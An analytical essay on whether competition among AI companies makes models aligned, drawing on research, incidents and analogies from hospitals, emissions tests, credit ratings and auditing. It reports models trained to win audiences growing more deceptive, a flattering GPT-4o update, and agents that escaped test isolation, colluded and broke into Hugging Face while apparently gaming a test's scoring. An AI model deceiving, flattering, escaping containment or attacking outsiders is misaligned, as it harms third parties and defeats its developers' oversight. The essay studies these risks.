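The researchers also calculated equilibria for three small markets with up to six companies. They invented the values for two and based the third on MovieLens ratings by fans of different genres. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second company helped her a great deal. But no language models competed in these simulations, so they test the mathematics and not the assumptions.

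### One model for everybody

The guarantee can fail when users have different goals and each company offers all of them the same model. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this example. Two companies know a fact that would help both Ann and Ben. The first company gains a little if Ann learns it but gains more if Ben doesn't. The second gains a little if Ben learns it but gains more if Ann doesn't. If the companies can offer each person a different model, the first tells Ann and the second tells Ben. If each company must offer both people the same model, it can't tell one without telling the other, so both companies may withhold the fact.

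With personalised models, by contrast, every user is nearly as well off as she would be with an aligned model that knew only what all the companies know. This requires each company's goal to split into a separate part for each user, and each user's goal to be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her.

This is awkward for Verdon, since the follow-up paper cites open models as an example of models that treat everybody alike. He could reply that people can retrain an open model to remove its maker's bias, which the paper's mathematics doesn't account for. A shared model can also work if it can reveal everything its maker knows and the maker gains only when users do. In tests on the OpinionQA surveys, the errors for this stricter condition on the maker's gains were about 40% larger than for the condition that suffices with personalised models.

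### Do real models make the same mistakes?

The companies' goals might surround the user's goal by chance. If every company tries to build exactly what the user wants and misses at random, any one model may be far off, but the errors tend to cancel out in a large group. Collina and colleagues calculate that, for a choice among three actions with ten possible states of the facts, 355 models would have a 95% chance of meeting the condition with an ε of 0.1. Fewer might be enough if the weights are well chosen, but the market has only a handful of frontier developers.

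The misses must also be independent, and real models' mistakes often aren't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. But when a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

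Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Competition to build the most capable model may therefore leave users with fewer mistakes overall but less chance that a rival model will catch the ones that remain.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Correlations between human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that many leading models make highly correlated predictions. The best results came from combining models that were both accurate and different, and Grok 4 was especially useful because its predictions were less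 like the others'.

Even when some model has the right answer, a user may not be able to tell which. On questions about Colombian law, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of the models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, which was right 90.5% of the time. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

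Sometimes no model has the right answer. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). The similarities between pairs of models would have predicted only 2.3%. However, 17 is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also look like a shared failure.

Using models from different companies doesn't reliably prevent them from making the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge other models' answers and found that mixing model families didn't consistently make their errors differ. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, which come from different companies, made errors that were more alike than those of two Qwen models of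 different sizes.

Some evidence, however, suggests that models are not all alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the error patterns of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. The correlation between Claude's and Gemini's forecasting errors was 0.74, so how much two models differ seems to depend on the task and perhaps on the version. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier claims that models all write alike, arguing that much of the measured similarity arises because the models are answering the same request, though some remains after allowing for this. It also reports that different instructions reliably make the answers more varied.

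Most of these studies measure mistakes about facts, while the theorem is about goals. If every model believes the same falsehood about a drug, the theorem can still hold even though the patient gets the wrong drug, because an aligned model with the same information would believe it too. Shared mistakes about what users want, not mistakes about facts, push the user's goal outside the convex hull, and exam questions and forecasts are weak evidence about those.

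### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou found that training models to win customers, votes or attention usually made them more deceptive. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. Each model wrote two messages for the same product, candidate or story. An audience of 20 invented characters, all played by another language model, then chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages and, in one version of the experiment, also trained them to predict the audience's comments.

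A stronger model then checked the messages for false or misleading content. The table gives the results for the version with comments. A model that had learned nothing would win 50% of contests against the same model before training.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
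| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, one pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, which was not in the product description. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the news story was at least 78. Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged harmful behaviour more often on social media.

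Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But the link between winning and deceiving is weaker than El and Zou suggest. After training, Qwen's pitches were more misleading but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's posts drew more attention and were more accurate. Most of the increases are also small in absolute terms, such as four more misleading pitches per thousand for Qwen. Because the comparison is with untrained models, any additional training might have caused some of the change.

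The experiment doesn't contradict the theorem, because its assumptions are different. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check them against the product description or learn which writer was more reliable. In the theorem, a user knows how well each model's advice serves her on average. A misleading model would lose her, whereas the customers in the experiment rewarded whatever sounded best. (Users of ordinary chatbots can make the same mistake when they reward flattery.)

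Both pitches in each contest also promoted the same product, so neither writer had anything to gain by telling customers that it wasn't worth buying, just as neither drug company wanted to recommend taking nothing. A rival selling a different watch case would have had a reason to point out that the claim about silicone was made up.

AI safety via debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, deliberately uses that motive. As Collina and colleagues describe it, two AI systems take turns arguing about a question, and a human judge picks the winner. Training rewards each system only for winning, so each gains by exposing the other's false claims. The hope is that honesty will be the best strategy because lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate therefore avoids the drug companies' shared reason to keep quiet, but it can't expose a mistake that neither system can recognise.

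### What happens to outsiders?

The theorem protects only the user. In the drug example, the patient both uses the model and experiences the results. In El and Zou's experiment, the seller uses the model, but its lies harm the customers. Under the theorem, a model that refused to exaggerate would count as misaligned with the seller.

The restaurant owner who wants fake reviews is in the same position as the seller. If every AI company cared enough about diners to make its model refuse, the owner's goal would lie outside the convex hull, and he would have no guarantee of getting his reviews. A shared bias would protect the public here, although it hurt the patients in the drug example. But if even one company wanted exactly what the owner wants, putting all the weight on that company would satisfy the condition. Competition would then guarantee him fake reviews as good as a perfectly obedient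 model could write.

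## What has commercial pressure done to AI systems so far?

The best evidence for the market claim comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that alignment researchers developed to get AI systems to do what people want. AI companies adopted it because it made their models more useful.

### A safety technique that customers liked

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and others published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to GPT-3, a language model that had been trained to predict the next word on web pages. GPT-3 wrote fluently but often failed to do what people asked. When somebody asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it replied with more requests for stories.

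*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings. They then trained GPT-3 by trial and error to write answers that the second model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

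The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

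Customers seem to have agreed with the contractors. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, about half the traffic on OpenAI's paid service went through InstructGPT before the company made it the default. Leike told Fortune (2022) that customers who had tried InstructGPT much preferred it, even though it did slightly worse on some academic tests. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the more aligned models were doing better "from a simple market perspective". OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the release as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to a product. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and training on human feedback became standard across the industry.

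This is roughly what Verdon would predict. Buyers could see at once whether a model followed instructions, and they chose the one that did. However, both models were OpenAI's, so the episode is better evidence of what customers want than of how competition between firms affects AI systems. Researchers had also worked on the technique for years before anyone could buy a model that used it.

Training on human feedback also made GPT-3 worse at some tasks, a loss that researchers call an "alignment tax", but OpenAI removed most of it by mixing in some of the original training data. Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax. InstructGPT therefore shows that customer demand will spread alignment methods that improve a product with little loss of performance. It doesn't show how customers would respond to a method that made a model safer but noticeably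 worse.

InstructGPT was aligned with its users but not very aligned with the public. It usually followed even harmful instructions, and when the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues called this obedience perhaps their models' greatest limitation. They also pointed out that the paying customer may be a business whose interests differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, the business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

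### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company. It put its annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at about $1 billion at the start of 2025. By the end of July 2026 the figure had passed $65 billion, according to a source quoted by Reuters. An accelerationist could take this as proof that competition rewards safety, because customers had a choice and chose the company that took safety seriously.

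Anthropic's models were also among the most capable. In late September 2026 its Claude Opus 5.5 led the general ranking of models published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests them. This makes it hard to tell whether customers chose Claude for its safety, since a programmer who cared only about getting working code would also have had good reason to buy it. OpenAI, which has a less cautious reputation, also grew quickly. Its annualised revenue rose from over 20 billion dollars in 2025 to over 40 billion by mid-August 2026, according to press reports.

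Separating demand for safety from demand for capability would require comparing equally capable models that differ in safety, or observing a company that changed only its safety policy. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause is close to the second case. Its sales kept growing, which suggests that few customers were paying mainly for the pledge. But Anthropic also released better models in the following months, which could have hidden the loss of some customers who objected to the change.

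Safety and capability are also hard to separate in principle. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful to its users. A reputation for caution may help a company hire researchers who then make its models more capable. Still, Anthropic's success shows that a company can spend heavily on safety and prosper, which some pessimists about competition would not have expected.

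### Does alignment that sells speed up the race?

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, accepts that the market rewards some alignment work but thinks this is part of the problem. He calls such work "a form of market-supplied safety". Companies pay for it because it makes their products acceptable to customers, governments and the press. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and human feedback made ChatGPT much more polite. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history, and its success helped start a race to build far more powerful systems.

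Nielsen worries mainly about the power these systems will give people, whether or not anyone loses control of them. A superintelligence that obeyed its user perfectly could help that user make a weapon. Consumer companies might train their models to refuse, but armies would want models with fewer limits, and criminals could remove the limits from an open model. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that removing them from one model cost only a few hundred dollars. No customer pays a chatbot company to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, so Nielsen expects the market to supply too little of that kind of safety.

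He adds that AI companies hire more alignment researchers as they grow, until company-funded safety work looks like the whole field. Jessica Dai, a computer scientist, makes a similar complaint in *The Artificiality of Alignment*. She argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". In her view, training a model on people's reactions produces a chatbot that sounds good but may not be good.

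Defenders of the early work on human feedback reply that it sped up AI development very little. They argue that other companies would soon have developed the technique, and that training a model only on examples of good conversations might have worked nearly as well. ChatGPT, they add, may owe more of its success to being free and easy to use than to human feedback. They also say that researchers have to solve simple alignment problems before they can study harder ones, and that making AI annoying to use is a poor way to slow its development.

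These are reasonable replies, but they create a problem for the market claim. If human feedback contributed little to ChatGPT's success, that success is weak evidence that customers reward alignment. If it contributed a lot, the evidence is stronger, but so is Nielsen's complaint. Accelerationists can welcome the second possibility because they want AI to develop faster, but people who think speed is dangerous have to count the faster development against the benefits.

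### When customers liked the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users in training. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check.

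Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the release that the model seemed slightly off. But it scored well on standard tests, none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, before any court or regulator had made it do so. The release began on Thursday, 24 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company withdrew the update after users complained about the model's tone. By Sunday OpenAI could also see the problem in its own monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Willison (2025), a programmer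 who writes about AI, had by then heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story.

Accelerationists can fairly cite this as a success. The failure was easy to see, anyone could post an example online, and dissatisfied users could switch to a rival. But customers' approval had also helped cause the failure. Someone may give a thumbs-up to a warm answer about a bad business plan long before the plan loses him his savings. El and Zou saw a similar effect when they trained small models to please a simulated audience, though in this case the ratings came from real customers.

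Customers also disagreed about how warm the model should be. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users found the new model cold and asked for the old one back. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Some of those who complained may have had good reasons, such as preferring GPT-4o's writing, but their protest shows that commercial pressure doesn't always discourage flattering models.

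### Companion chatbots

Companies were much slower to act when the harm happened in private. Character.AI runs an app where people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. She said the app had drawn him into an abusive relationship and failed to protect him when he talked about suicide.

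Character.AI announced some new protections for minors that month but still let them use its main product. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's case to go ahead. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October. Later that month, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, 21 months after Sewell's death. Its reasons included news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether the app had caused the deaths.

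In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had killed himself that April, filed a similar lawsuit against OpenAI. They said ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help, but it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month after the family sued. Adam had died two weeks before the flattering update, so the lawsuit concerns earlier versions of GPT-4o, and withdrawing the update could not have fixed the problems his parents describe.

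These cases are allegations, and suicide rarely has a single cause, but the cases still show where customer pressure is weak. Users share screenshots of foolish compliments because they are funny, but a lonely teenager is unlikely to publish conversations that he values, or to leave the app because of them. In both cases the parents raised the alarm only after their son had died. Pressure on the companies then came from lawsuits, regulators and the press rather than from customers. Liability was part of this pressure, and Verdon wants companies to be liable, so the episode supports his whole proposal better than it supports the idea that customers' choices are enough.

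Customers have even made a company reverse a restriction on its AI companion app. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner, to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of risks to children. Around the same time the company removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users were distressed, and in March the company restored the feature for existing customers. Adults may reasonably want such a feature, but pressure from these users would not have protected the children the Italian authority was worried about.

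### When outsiders were harmed

Users can cancel their accounts, but an outsider may have no dealings with the developer. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

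In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Anthropic had similar problems. According to Anadolu Agency, it disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. That month OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites. The Associated Press dated the probing to the summer.

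The developers had not wanted any of this, so the agents failed them as well as the public. But the customers' own work had not suffered, because most of the agents were in tests or training, where a break-in doesn't make the finished product worse at writing code or answering questions. A customer's only reasons to leave would have been concern for Hugging Face or fear that a similar agent might one day misbehave in their own company.

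There is little sign that many customers left OpenAI over the incidents. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annualised revenue near $70 billion in late September, well above the figure reported in mid-August. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. These figures are uncertain. Large customers also need months to change suppliers, and OpenAI might have grown faster without the incidents. Still, any market penalty was too small to see in the company's reported sales or the valuation it sought.

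Other consequences were easier to see. Both companies paused some of their work, and OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The FTC was also investigating the leading AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the incident can't have been the original reason.

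The pauses suggest that developers worry about more than short-term sales. They may fear a worse accident, new laws, or the resignation of their own researchers. Several companies had already released new models with extra safeguards in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. Few customers would have asked for those safeguards, and some probably found the extra refusals annoying. So companies do sometimes protect people who aren't paying them, but it is hard to credit competition for customers.

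### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a financial reason to find out which AI systems are dangerous, and some would rather not cover them. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some of their policies. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

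Other insurers saw an opportunity in covering AI. In 2025, Armilla, which assesses AI models, began working with insurers at Lloyd's of London to sell policies that cover losses when an AI system performs badly. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance with safety standards and audits. A business can therefore probably insure a chatbot, though perhaps not under its ordinary policy.

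The developers' own risks are harder to insure. An insurer can afford to pay when one hospital's assistant makes an expensive mistake, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to pay future claims. OpenAI's cover would pay for at most 15% of the damage from the $2 billion accident used earlier to illustrate liability.

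An accelerationist could reasonably see the insurance exclusions as a market signal, because a clinic that can't insure its AI assistant has a strong reason to demand better evidence of safety or do without the assistant. But a blanket exclusion, like a flat premium, gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one.

### How much do companies differ?

AI companies competing in the same market appear to treat safety differently, which suggests that competition doesn't determine how much each one spends on it. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which independent experts grade the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D, and Alibaba a D−.

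Competition therefore seems to leave managers some choice. The two companies with the best grades also had very large sales, so caution on this scale has not ruined them. However, the developers weren't all under quite the same pressure. Meta, for example, earns most of its money from advertising, and the Chinese companies answer to a different government.

The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish or tell the graders, and the institute campaigns for limits on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grades in December and then had to disclose the break-ins of 2026. That may mean good safety documents don't guarantee control over a company's agents, or that these two companies are more open about their failures than the others. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, the kind of safety that customers have the least opportunity to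 judge.

The specialists surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* also thought competition was dangerous. On average, they put the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if existing practices continued. If governments and companies took practical precautions, the specialists still put five risks above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities and the concentration of power, but competition was no longer among them. These estimates are opinions, but they suggest that many experts consider the race between developers one of the easier dangers to reduce.

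## What has competition done to safety in other industries?

Economists have measured how competition affected the quality of work at hospitals, garages and rating agencies, with mixed results. In England, hospitals with more rivals nearby had higher death rates in the 1990s but lower ones after a 2006 reform. In New York, garages with more rivals passed more cars in pollution tests. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether customers could see the quality that mattered and whether poor quality hurt them.

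### English hospitals before and after 2006

The National Health Service (NHS) treats patients free of charge, so its hospitals compete for contracts and referrals instead of patients' money. From 1991 the government encouraged this through an "internal market", in which public agencies bought care for people in their area and bargained with hospitals over price and quantity.

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003) examined what this did to quality by comparing death rates from heart attacks at hospitals that had many or few others within 30 minutes' drive. Ambulances usually take heart-attack patients to a nearby hospital, so a hospital can't easily improve its figures by attracting healthier patients. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it, so if competition affected quality, death rates at hospitals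 with many neighbours should have changed relative to those at isolated ones as the policy changed.

More competition between hospitals was associated with more deaths and shorter waiting times. Buyers could see waiting times, but Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals in competitive areas had cut the kinds of quality that nobody measured. The harm may not have been large. *Does Competition Between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?* (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2004), a separate analysis of the years 1995 to 1998, estimated only a small effect.

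The 2006 reform made hospitals compete for patients through better or faster care instead of lower prices. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, every patient got a choice of five hospitals, and the government paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. Patients also received information about quality and waiting times. A hospital that saved money by employing fewer nurses could no longer use the savings to undercut its neighbours.

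Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, studied how a pro-competition reform affected 162 hospitals, each of which discharged about 68,000 patients a year. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deaths per 100 patients fell from 10 to 8 where hospitals had many rivals, and from 10 to 9 where they had few. Because medicine was improving everywhere, the researchers would attribute only the extra fall of 1 to the reform. In the real data, patients in areas with more scope for competition became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

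This method assumes that both groups of hospitals would have improved equally without the reform. City hospitals, which have the most neighbours, might have been improving faster for other reasons. Bevan and Skellern reviewed the English evidence in the medical journal BMJ and questioned whether it supported the government's plans to extend competition.

Both episodes fit the idea that competition improves what buyers can observe and may damage what they can't. But the price rules changed along with the information buyers had, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Accelerationists can reasonably cite the second episode as a success for customer choice, though the government designed that market and set its prices.

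### Customers who prefer a lenient inspector

New York's emissions tests also had fixed prices and a result that customers could see, but competition made the tests worse. The state requires cars to pass a pollution test at a licensed private garage. Most motorists want their car to pass even if it pollutes too much, and a garage that passes it can hope for years of repair work from them.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed about 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations. Those with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each extra competitor made less difference than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. New garages, which had few customers and a high risk of closing, were more lenient than established ones.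 Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

Bennett and colleagues used the rules of the test to check whether areas with many garages simply had cleaner cars. Cars built before 1996 take an exhaust test that a dishonest mechanic can fake, for instance by testing a cleaner car in its place. In 2004 the state began testing newer cars through their onboard computers. Competition increased leniency most for the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which cheating would explain but cleaner cars would not. Bennett and colleagues also cite studies from California, Mexico and New York that estimated garages fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail.

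Competition gave motorists and NHS patients more of what they wanted. Patients wanted to survive, which harmed nobody else, but motorists wanted their cars to pass emissions tests, and other people had to breathe the exhaust. In AI terms, the garages that tested the cars were aligned with their users but not with the public.

Credit ratings create a similar conflict. A rating agency grades the risk that a borrower will fail to repay. The borrower pays for the grade and wants a high one, but the investors who use it for free want it to be accurate. Regulators also rely on the grades, for example to limit which bonds a pension fund may hold.

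For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business. Then a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this difference to study the effect of competition.

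As Fitch's share of the credit ratings in an industry rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting defaults. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, companies with a low ("speculative") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a high ("investment") rating. They were only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

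One possible reason is that a default may come years after the rating, so an agency that gives honest grades loses some customers now in return for a better reputation later. That reputation is worth less if a new competitor will take part of the future business anyway. Borrowers may also shop around for the agency that grades them most generously.

Fitch might instead have grown fastest in industries where something else was making ratings less reliable. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations and found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's borrowing or profitability. Companies' accounts predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries don't seem to have been harder to judge. Still, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, thought the question needed re-examining, because hidden factors may have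 affected both Fitch's market share and the grades. They compared Becker and Milbourn's view with the opposing view that agencies value their reputations too much to inflate grades.

The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of government debt from 2000 to 2016 and found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. DBRS seems to have used lenient ratings to win business. The study also found that pressure from regulators reduced rating inflation.

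### A market in a laboratory

Real markets differ in many ways at once, so Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter built small artificial ones and changed one feature at a time. In their experiment, 936 participants traded in groups of four buyers and four sellers for 16 rounds (*The Economics of Credence Goods*, 2011).

In each round, a buyer had either a minor problem or a serious one, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. An expensive treatment fixed either problem and cost the seller 6 points. A cheap one cost 2 points but fixed only minor problems. A buyer whose treatment worked got 10 points minus the price. A buyer who stayed out of the market got 1.6 points.

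The researchers then combined four conditions in every possible way:

- Under liability, a seller had to provide a treatment that worked.
- Under verifiability, a seller could charge only for the treatment actually provided.
- With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- With competition, buyers saw the prices of all four sellers and chose one.

The table shows results from seven of the 16 combinations. The last column gives the gains from trade as a share of the largest possible gains.

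| Conditions | Buyers who traded | Serious problems that got the cheap treatment | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Competition and verifiability | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Competition, reputation and verifiability | 93% | 36% | 46% |
| Liability | 82% | Not possible | 84% |
| Liability and competition | 99% | Not possible | 92% |

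Competition brought more buyers into the market and lowered prices, but it did not make sellers more honest. Without any safeguards, sellers gave the cheap treatment for 73% of serious problems with competition and 53% without it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Buyers in the competitive market paid less but earned an average of 1.2 points, which was less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. When sellers were also liable, buyers earned 4.6 points under competition.

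Reputation did little by itself because each buyer knew only about his own past dealings, and a buyer with a minor problem could not discover that the seller would have cheated him over a serious one. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which buyers always found out about poor quality afterwards, and reputation and competition both worked much better. This supports Verdon's view that free information makes markets work, as long as somebody has the information to share.

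Verifiability alone helped very little, with gains of 16%, because a buyer who knows which treatment he received still doesn't know whether he needed the other one. It helped more when combined with competition, and most when buyers could also recognise sellers. Similarly, when an AI company publishes which safety tests it ran, most customers can't tell whether those were the right tests.

Liability had by far the largest effect, which supports the part of Verdon's argument that relies on it. However, the experiment made it impossible for a seller to provide a treatment that failed, so no buyer had to hire a lawyer or prove anything, and no seller could go bankrupt before paying. This is closer to a perfectly enforced safety standard than to a real court. Dulleck and colleagues warn that strict liability is hard to impose where a court can't establish whether a treatment worked. The experiment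 also had no bystanders, so it shows only how liability protects buyers.

Even in the market with no safeguards or competition, 27% of sellers gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. An economist who assumed that everyone was selfish would not have predicted this, and some AI companies may similarly take more care than their customers require. But with both liability and competition, sellers earned only 1.2 points on average, less than if they had not traded. A real company in that position would have to leave the market or find a way to cut costs.

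### Who pays the auditor?

Verdon expects auditing firms to appear without a law requiring them, and rating agencies partly support this. Fitch dates from 1913, and investors want an outside opinion of borrowers. Whether auditors tell the truth is a harder question, and a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested it directly.

Factories there that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors need a licence, which they can lose for a false report, and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new system and left the rest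 on the old one.

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of readings for particles in chimney smoke as above the legal limit. Independent engineers at the same plants found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. Some auditors had probably skipped some measurements. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000.

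The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Auditors became about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Better incentives made individual audit firms more honest. Firms working under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

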